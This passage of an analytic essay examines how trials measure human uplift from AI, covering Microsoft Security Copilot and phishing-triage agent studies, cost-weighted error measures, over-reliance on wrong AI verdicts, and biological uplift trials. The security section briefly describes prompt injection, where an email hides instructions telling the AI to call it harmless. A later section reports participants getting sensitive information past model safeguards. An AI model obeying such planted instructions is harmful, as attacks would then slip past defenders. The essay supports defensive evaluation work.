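| "Copilot reduced my effort on this task" | 85% agreed | 90% agreed |
| "Copilot made me more productive" | 92% | 90% |
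| "Copilot helped me improve the quality of my work" | 93% | 92% |
| Would want Copilot next time | 97% | 93% |

Beginners gained five times as much accuracy as the other group, yet slightly fewer of them wanted to use Copilot again. The researchers write that beginners rated it somewhat more favourably, partly because of their larger gains, but the study's figures show this only for effort. Comparing only two groups is a weak test, and the ratings were so high that there was little room for a difference to appear. Still, a buyer could not have used these ratings to tell which group Copilot helped more.

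Microsoft says on a promotional page that it measured Copilot's effect by subtracting one group's "performance and sentiments" from the other's. It can't have calculated the 97% figure this way, because the control group has no corresponding figure.

Beginners also thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control arm took only five minutes longer. Many people in the control arm had given up and guessed, so a fair comparison would show a larger saving. The whitepaper concludes that participants "can feel how much more productive they are", which is hard to reconcile with an average estimate seven times the measured difference.

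### How the researchers adjusted for accuracy

Because people without Copilot often gave up quickly, the researchers estimated how long the control arm would have needed to match the Copilot users' accuracy. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, give the method in full. They first fit a line to the control arm's results:

time = α + β × accuracy

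They then put the AI arm's average accuracy into this equation and compare the answer with the AI arm's actual time:

time saved = (α + β × average accuracy with AI) − average time with AI

Suppose the control arm averages 60 minutes and 5 points, and each extra point is associated with six more minutes. People with the tool average 45 minutes and 7 points. The simple saving is 15 minutes, or 25%. But at that rate the control arm would be expected to need 72 minutes to score 7, so the adjusted saving is 27 minutes, or 37.5%.

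This method assumes that people in the control arm could raise their scores by working longer, at the rate the line implies. But slow workers may score higher because they are more careful, and extra time would not make others more careful. On one set of questions in Bono and Xu's trial, slower people in the control arm scored lower, so the line implied that working faster would have raised their accuracy. The researchers also calculated the uncertainty by resampling only the control arm, which ignores chance variation among the Copilot users and makes the savings look more certain than they are. A trial that uses this adjustment should also report the unadjusted times.

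### Trials with IT administrators

Bono and Xu's trial included 181 freelancers who managed accounts and devices in a simulated organisation. Copilot users were 34.5% more accurate and took 29.8% less time after the adjustment. The benefit depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Change in accuracy | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | +146% | −61% |
| Select all that apply | +22% | −24% |
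| Choose one answer | +12% (not significant) | +25% |

Everyone who had Copilot wanted to use it next time. Copilot saved an average of 18 minutes, but 42% of users thought it had saved them more than 30.

The trial also asked both arms to rate their agreement with nine statements about the work, and these ratings showed a difference in workload but not the large difference in accuracy. Copilot users scored a third higher on accuracy, yet both arms gave almost the same rating to "I felt effective doing this task" (88.3 out of 100 for Copilot users and 87.9 for the control arm). Copilot users did find the work much less draining (21 against 37) and less effort (32 against 45).

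A year later, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* tested an AI agent that suggests changes to the rules about who can log in to an organisation's systems. The 79 administrators with the agent scored 48% higher than the 83 without it (2.66 out of 4, compared with 1.80). They also took 35% less time (40 minutes, compared with 62), or 43% less after the adjustment.

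The gain was largest when administrators had to spot missing protections. Scores on that task tripled, but only from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 1, so even with the agent their answers were often wrong. On another task, administrators had to bring new users under existing security rules, and they got full marks if they chose the right rule and included at least half of the right users. An attacker needs only one unprotected account, so this marking hides errors that matter. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure over-reliance, and they did not report whether administrators liked the agent.

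### Why overall accuracy misleads

A tool can make analysts more accurate overall while letting more attacks through. Suppose analysts review 1,000 emails, of which 50 are malicious.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 40 | 35 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 15 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Correct verdicts | 89.5% | 96.6% |
| Loss, if a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1 | 1,095 | 1,519 |

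The last row weights each kind of error by its cost:

loss = missed attacks × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Accuracy went up because most emails are harmless, so the 76 false alarms the tool prevented outnumber the five extra attacks it let through. Someone who marked every email as harmless would be 95% correct but catch no attacks. In this example, the tool is worth having only if a missed attack does less harm than about 15 false alarms (76 ÷ 5).

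The figures for unaided analysts are realistic. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people without AI missed 25.3% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of legitimate ones. They classified 82.1% of the emails correctly, and nearly half the emails were phishing. With the same error rates, they would classify 88% correctly if only 5% were phishing, but they would be no better at spotting it.

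Security researchers often report an F1 score instead, which ignores harmless emails that people correctly leave alone:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught ÷ (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + missed attacks)

F1 doesn't solve the problem, because it counts a miss and a false alarm equally. In the example, the tool raises F1 by 56%, from 0.43 to 0.67, but the loss also rises by 39%.

Costs also determine how suspicious an analyst should be. An alert is worth investigating if the expected cost of ignoring it is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, express this as a threshold:

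investigate if probability of attack ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth investigating when its probability of being malicious is above about 9%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%. An analyst who sees "20% likely to be malicious" may find the number reassuring and close an alert that they should have investigated. In a simulation by Chowdhury and Tanvir, misleading confidence displays led to many more missed attacks, but the simulation involved no real analysts and relied on assumptions about how they would react.

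Organisations will disagree about how much damage a missed attack does, and few can estimate it well. If a trial report gives missed attacks and false alarms separately, readers can decide for themselves how heavily to weigh each.

### The phishing triage agent

The difference between overall accuracy and attacks caught affects the best-known result of Microsoft's phishing trial. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. The trial randomly assigned 167 analysts to three arms, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One arm saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. Another saw the emails in the same order but did not know an AI was involved. The control arm saw the emails in random order.

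Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and were 77% more accurate. Both figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes and closes every email it judges harmless, so that people check only the ones it flags. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the sample, but only 11 of those were malicious, and an agent that misses one attack in five would catch all 11 about 9% of the time. In Microsoft's measurements on larger samples, the agent caught close to 80% of attacks, and close to 80% of the emails it judged malicious were malicious.

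| | Control arm | With a perfect agent | With an 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| Share of flagged emails that were malicious | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Attacks found per minute, relative to control | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The 77% is the rise in F1 from 0.53 to 0.93. With the more realistic agent, F1 still rises by 48%, but analysts catch fewer attacks. An attack now has to get past two filters, because the agent must flag it and then the analyst must agree:

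attacks caught = share the agent flags × share of those the analyst confirms = 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70

To match the control arm's 79%, the agent would have to flag about 90% of attacks (0.79 ÷ 0.88).

In Bono's trial, the rate of attacks caught fell by four percentage points after adjusting for analysts' experience. Because the fall was not statistically significant, Bono concludes that the gains in productivity come without a loss of protection. But one of the trial's stated questions was whether detection would stay within a narrow band, such as three points either way. An estimated fall of four points that is too imprecise to distinguish from zero can't show that it did.

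The unadjusted figures imply about 17 more missed attacks and about 260 fewer false alarms with the 80% agent in 1,000 emails with the trial's mix of 200 malicious and 800 harmless. The agent would do more harm than good if one missed attack did more harm than about 15 false alarms. Participants earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and at that ratio the agent is clearly worth having. The calculation leaves out the hours the agent saves, which analysts could spend looking for other attacks.

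### When the AI is wrong or deceived

Since the agent had made no mistakes on the sample, Bono planted two in each queue by giving one malicious email a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email a "malicious" verdict. Analysts who saw the false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control arm. The false "malicious" verdict made little difference. Analysts who saw it flagged the harmless email 54% of the time, compared with 48% in the control arm.

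Analysts caught 54% of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared, even though the researchers had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, which made it reasonable to trust those verdicts. Bono argues that people should not check the emails the agent has cleared because they would mostly agree with it, but without checks all of those attacks would be missed. In the same 1,000 emails, an 80% agent would clear 40 attacks and about 760 harmless emails. At roughly 1.8 minutes each, checking all of them would take 24 hours and catch about 22 attacks. Many organisations would consider an hour or so of work per attack worthwhile. Others could check a random sample of cleared emails, which would at least show how many attacks the agent was missing.

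*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Security tools can also make mistakes because someone has deceived them. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that tell the AI to classify the email as harmless, which is called prompt injection. Ordinary mistakes are spread over many emails, but an attacker can keep reusing a trick that works, so an agent that catches 80% of ordinary phishing might catch none of that attacker's emails. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security staff from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts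 to Missed Attacks*. The staff repeatedly brought up attacks on the AI itself, which the researchers had left off their list of risks.

None of the Microsoft trials described here tested an AI that had been deceived. Bono's planted errors came from swapping the agent's explanations, not from emails written to fool it. A stronger trial would hire people to attack the tool, let them practise against it, and compare how many of their attacks analysts catch with and without it. It should include attacks that the tool calls harmless and attacks that it doesn't mention, because *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people using automated aids both follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the aid didn't flag.

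A trial also needs plenty of cases in which the AI is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the US Military Academy rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An analyst who ignores a good tool can also miss attacks. If the AI is wrong too often in a trial, participants will learn to distrust it more than they would at work.

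### Trials outside Microsoft

Large randomised trials by researchers with no stake in the tool are scarce. In one randomised trial, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 analysts investigated two alerts with or without an AI tool from the company Dropzone AI. The Alliance is a non-profit industry body, but it produced the study jointly with Dropzone AI, which calls the study independent in a press release.

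Analysts with the tool finished 45 to 61% faster. The Cloud Security Alliance reported in its summary that they were 22 to 29% more accurate, but the scores in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) show smaller gains. Analysts scored 97% with the tool and 86% without it on one alert, and 85% and 81% on the other, which are relative improvements of 13% and 5%. The study focused on alerts where a person had to confirm a malicious finding, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

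Academic researchers have run smaller studies. For *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 experts and 24 beginners for 109 hours as they worked out what a program does without seeing its source code, which defenders do to understand malicious software. In a conference summary of the study, Basque reports that AI roughly doubled the rate at which beginners came to understand the software but hardly helped experts. Microsoft's first trials found the same pattern in accuracy, which is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on who ran the study.

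### Five measures to report together

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Missed attacks, as a share of all attacks | A tool that looks accurate because it dismisses more alerts |
| False alarms, as a share of harmless events | A tool that catches attacks by flagging almost everything |
| Time per correct verdict | Speed that comes from guessing |
| Both error rates when the AI is wrong or deceived | Analysts who have stopped checking |
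| Calibration of analysts' confidence | Analysts who don't know which verdicts need a second look |

Tests of AI agents working without people already report some of these measures. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent missed 14 of 475 attacks and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. Its overall accuracy of about 88% would not, on its own, show that it erred far more often on harmless cases. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports missed attacks alongside the share of alerts that the agent passes on to people, since an agent could avoid missing any attack by passing on every alert.

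Time per correct verdict is useful only alongside the error rates. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judged alerts with four kinds of AI explanation. The last column shows the average time divided by the share of correct verdicts.

| Explanation | Correct | Workload (0 to 100) | Trust (0 to 100) | Seconds per correct verdict |
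|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 65% | 37.5 | 54.2 | 28.3 |
| Written reason | 71% | 42.1 | 62.7 | 23.5 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 58.3 | 71.4 | 27.2 |
| Confidence level with optional reason | 82% | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23.3 |

People took almost the same time per correct verdict with the written reason as with the combined version, but they made more mistakes with the written reason (29% against 18%). Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, does not report how many of the mistakes were missed attacks.

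Calibration matters because analysts decide which cases to pass to a colleague partly by how sure they feel. In the Cloud Security Alliance study, participants in one arm were more accurate, but average confidence was similar in both arms, at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review presents this as a sign that the tool did not create false assurance, but these averages don't show whether people felt less sure when they were wrong.

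For the primary outcome, researchers could choose the cost-weighted loss, with the cost ratio fixed in advance. Or they could state beforehand the largest rise in missed attacks they would accept, and count the tool as safe only if the confidence interval rules out a larger one. Both options require many attacks. A trial needs about 290 attacks per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed attacks from 20% to 30%, even if every verdict is independent. The phishing trial had 260 to 295 per arm, and each analyst judged five. If only 5% of emails are malicious, as in the earlier example, 290 attacks would mean 5,800 emails per arm. Researchers therefore include a higher proportion of attacks than analysts normally see, which may make participants more alert than they are at work.

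### What satisfaction is good for

Buyers have good reason to ask whether analysts like a tool, because a tool they refuse to use won't catch any attacks. Satisfaction may also affect how long analysts stay in their jobs. Thurner and colleagues cite earlier research that links burnout in security teams to workload, poor support from managers and the number of false alarms. If a tool makes the work less draining, as Copilot did for the IT administrators, experienced analysts may be less likely to quit. A two-hour trial can't measure this benefit, which could be worth more than a few points of accuracy.

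Some evidence also links attitudes to performance. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which 865 people used a tool that detects fake websites. People whose trust was well calibrated relied on the tool more and were keener to use it in future, and those who relied on it more avoided more phishing sites. Attitudes can also worsen with experience, as in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), where participants in a live hacking contest became less willing to use AI in future contests after trying it. But contestants can usually tell whether they have solved a puzzle, whereas an analyst who dismisses a real attack as harmless may not learn of the mistake for months.

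But a favourable attitude can make people less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which those who thought more highly of AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. In Rajhans's study, the explanation with the lowest workload also had the lowest accuracy. People may also want a tool for reasons unrelated to its quality. Most of the staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed did not think language models were ready for core decisions such as analysing incidents, but they were very willing to adopt them, partly because they felt competition left them little choice.

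Buyers should therefore use satisfaction only to choose between tools that have already met a limit on missed attacks. Where possible, organisations should also measure the benefits that satisfaction is supposed to predict, such as logged use, resignations, and accuracy at the end of a long shift, though this takes months. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes about 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where researchers built an AI assistant and studied how analysts used it on live cases. The study had no randomised control arm, but a deployment of that length could include one if the centre randomly chose which shifts had the tool.

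## Which measures to use for human uplift in biological risk assessments

AI developers and governments run uplift trials in biology to find out whether a model gives people a dangerous ability they could not get from the internet. A chatbot that answers hard questions about viruses may add little, because the answers may already be online or a beginner would still fail in the laboratory.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that need similar skills. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes checking how well the benefit from AI on one task predicts the benefit on similar tasks. But nobody can safely check how well the benefit on a harmless task predicts the benefit on the harmful one, so an uplift trial is always indirect evidence of danger.

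A trial can also miss a dangerous model altogether, and how likely that is depends largely on what the researchers choose to measure.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing hands-on laboratory work. It took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which arm they were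 in.

Participants used safe materials to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions for reaching it. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which arm they came from. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The table shows the share of each arm that succeeded. Some of the percentages are calculated from the differences and ratios in the paper.

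| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

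None of these differences was statistically significant. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI arm and 63% of the control arm succeeded in growing cells, a statistically significant difference. That comparison excludes people who dropped out, although 64 people remained in each arm.

The primary result depends on only nine people who finished the tasks, four with AI and five without. If two more AI users had finished, the AI arm would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% against 6.6%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

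Because only nine people finished the core sequence, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but it uses far more of the data than a count of who finished.

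AI users also seemed to get further before failing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed the step. These results are weaker evidence than 21 separate findings would be, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones and was counted each time. Four of the steps were participants' own reports that they had started a task, and another three were requests for materials, whether or not the materials were correct. In the DNA task, AI users made their first request sooner than the control arm but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

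The clearest gain was in time. AI users successfully grew cells about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

### What the participants said

Hong and colleagues collected several kinds of self-report.

| Question | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of chatbots, baseline survey (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Effort, first and last week | 5.7, then 5.1 | 5.7, then 5.4 |
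| Frustration, first and last week | 5.1, then 4.1 | 5.1, then 4.5 |
| Own performance, first and last week | 5.8, then 5.1 | 5.0, then 4.5 |
| Belief that AI helped, or would have helped | Fell | Rose |
| Most helpful resource | YouTube | YouTube |
| Used AI against the rules | Not applicable | 4 of 76 |

Between the second week and the last, AI users became less convinced that AI had helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have. Neither belief matches the scores well, because AI probably brought its users some benefit but did not raise their completion rate. The size of the change in beliefs is unclear, since the paper gives no figures for them in its text and a caption describes them as predictions of success, speed and number of attempts.

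The researchers argue that AI users lost faith because of the AI's limitations rather than the difficulty of the work, since both arms gave similar ratings for frustration, effort and performance. But the performance ratings differed by 0.8 points in the first week, about half a standard deviation, which is unlikely to be chance with roughly 75 people in each arm. The difference is hard to interpret because the ratings come from the NASA-TLX, and the published table doesn't show whether a high performance score means success or failure.

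The vote for YouTube also needs careful interpretation. More people named it than named any single AI model, but AI users divided their votes among several models and spent more time with AI than with any single website. The result still suggests that novices value seeing a technique performed, which text can't easily replace.

### A computer-based study and a small pilot

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on written and programming tasks. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one test about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without, while experts without AI scored 31%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four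 tests with an expert comparison. The AI alone often scored higher than novices using AI.

The study included 57 people, but only ten answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight sets. These ten alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. The other 47 each did the programming tasks in one randomly assigned condition. The large effect therefore depends heavily on ten people, and it may not hold for others who use AI differently.

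*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 26% of the time.

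After a second attempt, the gap narrowed to four of five in the AI arm against three of five in the control arm. But the paper also reports that only one more person in the control arm succeeded the second time, which would make two of five. Experts helped participants who were stuck, which probably helped the control arm more and made the AI look less useful. The researchers present the work as a pilot and do not claim to have measured the size of the effect.

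### Why the results differ so much

Part of the difference between 4.16 and 1.42 is arithmetic. The 1.42 compares the probabilities of success, whereas the confidence interval around the 4.16 is for an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [share correct with AI ÷ share wrong with AI] ÷ [share correct without AI ÷ share wrong without AI]

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. AI users were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, although the odds ratio was 4.16. The gap between these two measures is wider when success is common. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

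The larger difference comes from the work itself. A chatbot can answer a question outright, but in a laboratory it can only give advice, and the novice still has to follow it with steady hands and notice when something looks wrong. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models also often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, one of the three core tasks. Only 16% of the AI arm completed that task, so no more than 16% could complete the core sequence, even with AI's help on the other two tasks.

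The control arm's resources matter too. In one of the programming tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper behind the problem. AI users then scored 53% and the control arm 58%, which is no real difference. The researchers suggest that AI had mainly been helping people find the right source. That is plausible, although they accidentally left out a required part of the task's instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

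Time limits have a similar effect. If everyone succeeds eventually, a trial with a short deadline will show a large gain in success rate, while one with a long deadline will show only a gain in speed. The eight-week trial gave the control arm many chances to catch up.

### Choosing the outcomes

End-to-end success should usually be the primary outcome, because someone who fails at one essential step has not made anything dangerous. It is also hard to fake or misjudge if blinded staff test the final product. However, it may be very rare. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, so that there is room for AI to help. The experience of Hong and colleagues suggests that such tasks can be too hard. If almost nobody in either arm completes the task, the trial will find no uplift even if AI helped a great deal with the earlier steps. A larger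 pilot would help researchers choose a suitable difficulty.

Partial progress should therefore be the main supporting outcome. Each step needs a definition fixed in advance and a check that doesn't rely on self-report. Opening a task or ordering the wrong materials should not count as progress. The pilot's researchers also recommend letting people attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. Hong and colleagues required participants to succeed in growing cells before they could try to produce the harmless virus, and a larger share of the AI arm reached that stage. Of those who had succeeded with cells, about 26% of AI users and 21% of the control arm went on to produce the virus. The ratio between the arms is 1.23 in this group, compared with 1.54 among all participants, so the AI arm's lead may have come partly from the earlier task.

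Time and the number of attempts are worth recording for each verified step. Saving six days may not matter to a patient attacker with plenty of supplies, but it could matter to one who has little money or expects to be caught. Because many people never finish, researchers should report how many had succeeded by each date, not just the average time for those who finished.

The fourth outcome is how often people notice and correct mistakes. A novice using a chatbot can make their own error or follow one of the AI's, and in either case they fail unless someone catches it. Researchers could find the AI's wrong suggestions in the chat logs and report the share that participants rejected or corrected before acting on them, with a higher share indicating less over-reliance.

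Zhang and colleagues report that AI raised the frequency of major error correction by 37 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 67. Their figure is a weak version of this measure because a language model estimated it mainly from what participants wrote, and answers written with AI were longer and often contained the AI's own text. A participant could paste in a passage that describes correcting an error without having noticed the error.

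### Feeling helped and being helped

Participants' own reports of how much a model helped them can make it look more dangerous than it is. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI users were more confident than the control arm at every stage, but when they said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. If a developer had asked them how capable they had become, many would have overstated their ability.

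Self-report can also make a dangerous model look harmless. In the same study, AI use was associated with a rise of 39 percentage points in expressions of frustration, even though AI users were far more accurate. In the laboratory trial, participants became less confident that AI was helping them, though it probably was. Novices remember the model's wrong answers, but they don't see that beginners in the control arm are progressing more slowly.

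People may also misidentify the kind of help that mattered. When asked which use of AI had been most valuable, 35% of participants chose explaining concepts, 25% chose finding information and 12% chose spotting errors. But AI had no clear effect on how often people explained or researched things themselves, while error correction seemed to increase. If that increase is real, a developer who relied on participants' opinions might restrict the wrong kind of help.

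Someone who wrongly believes they can make a biological weapon may be more likely to try, and even a failed attempt can hurt people. This is a reason to measure confidence as a separate outcome, not as a substitute for ability.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

If an uplift trial fails to detect a dangerous model, the harm could be enormous and impossible to undo. A false alarm leads the developer to delay a release or add unnecessary filters, and biologists with legitimate questions get more refusals, but these effects are usually reversible. Extra safeguards can therefore be worthwhile even if dangerous uplift is unlikely.

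Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend reversing some habits of ordinary research in uplift trials. They suggest recruiting enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and correcting less strictly for multiple comparisons. To support a claim of safety, they recommend an equivalence test, which requires the data to rule out any effect above a limit set in advance, like the limit on missed attacks suggested in the previous section.

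The conclusion then depends heavily on the limit they choose. Vaccaro and colleagues measure harmful uplift by a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might cause concern. By that standard, the laboratory trial was reassuring, since its interval for the core sequence ended at 2.62. But it didn't rule out a doubling. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 45 people per arm for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold rise. Detecting a doubling would take about 440 per arm, and Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 per arm.

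The ratio can also easily mislead by chance in a small trial. Vaccaro and colleagues treat a result as a sign of a new capability if nobody succeeds without AI but someone does with it, because the ratio is then infinite. Suppose each arm has five people, and each person has a 6.6% chance of success with or without AI. There is a 71% chance that nobody in the control arm succeeds and a 29% chance that someone in the AI arm does, so about one trial in five would suggest a new capability even though AI had no effect.

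Vaccaro and colleagues also say that the ratio allows comparisons between studies with different kinds of score. This works for probabilities, but not for quality ratings without a true zero. A plan that improves from 1 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 has a ratio of 2. If the same scale is renumbered from 0 to 4, the same improvement is from 0 to 1 and the ratio is infinite. Trials should report the success rate in each arm as well as the ratio, so readers can see how many more people succeeded.

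### Fixed thresholds and reporting standards

Another approach is to set several tests in advance and count uplift as material only if a model passes them. Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tried this on an unreleased model in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They had 527 non-experts write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some worked with the model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans, which nobody carried out, without knowing how people had produced them.

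To show material uplift, the model had to improve at least one measure by at least 10% of the measure's range, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. This had to hold for both new and revised plans. In biology, the model did not meet this standard, although experts rated 19% of its instruction as expert-level or better. Expert-quality instruction provides no uplift if people can write equally good plans without it. Only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and reports that the new version no longer crossed the thresholds.

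These thresholds protect mainly against false alarms, which is the opposite of what Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Differences and ratios can disagree in both directions. Suppose experts give plans written without AI a 1% chance of success and plans written with it a 9% chance. The rise of eight percentage points is below Amazon's threshold of ten, but the ratio is 9, well above 5. If the accuracy of plans rises from 5 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the rise exceeds Amazon's threshold, but the ratio is only 1.3. For rare events with catastrophic results, a small rise with a large ratio matters more, so a threshold for the probability of success should account for the starting point.

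Readers can judge these choices only if developers publish them. In 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in the documents that accompany new models. Gupta and colleagues cite the paper's finding that no model report met all the criteria. In the earlier work listed by Vaccaro and colleagues, four of nine public evaluations of harmful tasks did not give a sample size, and only one of the nine made its data available.

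A reporting standard can stop developers from describing a small, inconclusive trial as proof of safety. For uplift trials, it should require developers to report at least the success rate in each arm, the resources available to the control arm, the model versions, whether safeguards were on, and the largest effect consistent with the data. It should require the same detail for self-reports, including the exact question and the number of people who answered.

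### What self-report is good for

Self-report is the best available way to learn about some kinds of rule-breaking. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the laboratory's devices, but they couldn't see what people did at home. In an exit survey of the 76 control participants, 65 said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once, two said they had used it occasionally, and seven didn't answer. Excluding the four who admitted using AI did not change any conclusion. Even if all seven who didn't answer had also used it, the total would be 11 of 76, or 14%, which could hide only a small part of a real effect. Some people may have lied, though an amnesty like the one described earlier could encourage honesty.

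Participants can also explain why they failed, which a score does not show. In the Los Alamos pilot, people complained that ChatGPT's answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed the work. During preparations for the pilot, volunteers said that an earlier version with sound and video was distracting, and the researchers saw that its instructions included pressing red buttons that did not exist. A developer can use such accounts to predict which improvements would increase uplift. For example, clearer instructions or better recognition of equipment might remove an obstacle that currently protects against misuse.

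Participants' accounts are also useful on a third subject, safeguards, if researchers ask about them directly. Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that 89.6% of AI users "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, these are people who gave no indication of difficulty, and the researchers identified difficulties mainly from free text. Someone who met a refusal but didn't mention it would therefore count as having had no trouble. The figure is still concerning, since people who struggled for hours with refusals would probably complain. A better study would ask everyone how many refusals they met and how they got past them, then compare the answers with the chat logs. It would also need to keep the normal safeguards on, which the laboratory trial did not.

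### Newer models and expert users

A large laboratory trial takes so long that the models it tests are out of date when the results appear. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Their participants used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only in the later weeks. The trial is good evidence that those models did not increase novices' success at hands-on work many times over, but it is much weaker evidence about today's models, especially if they now handle DNA assembly better, since that task held back almost every participant.

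Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on cheaper tests, and running a new trial only when the prediction is worrying. This would save time, but there are too few comparable trials to fit such a prediction reliably. Existing results also give reason for doubt, because models that beat experts on written virology questions had little measurable effect on whether novices could complete laboratory work. For now, when a new model improves on the tasks that stopped most people, a developer could repeat only those tasks.

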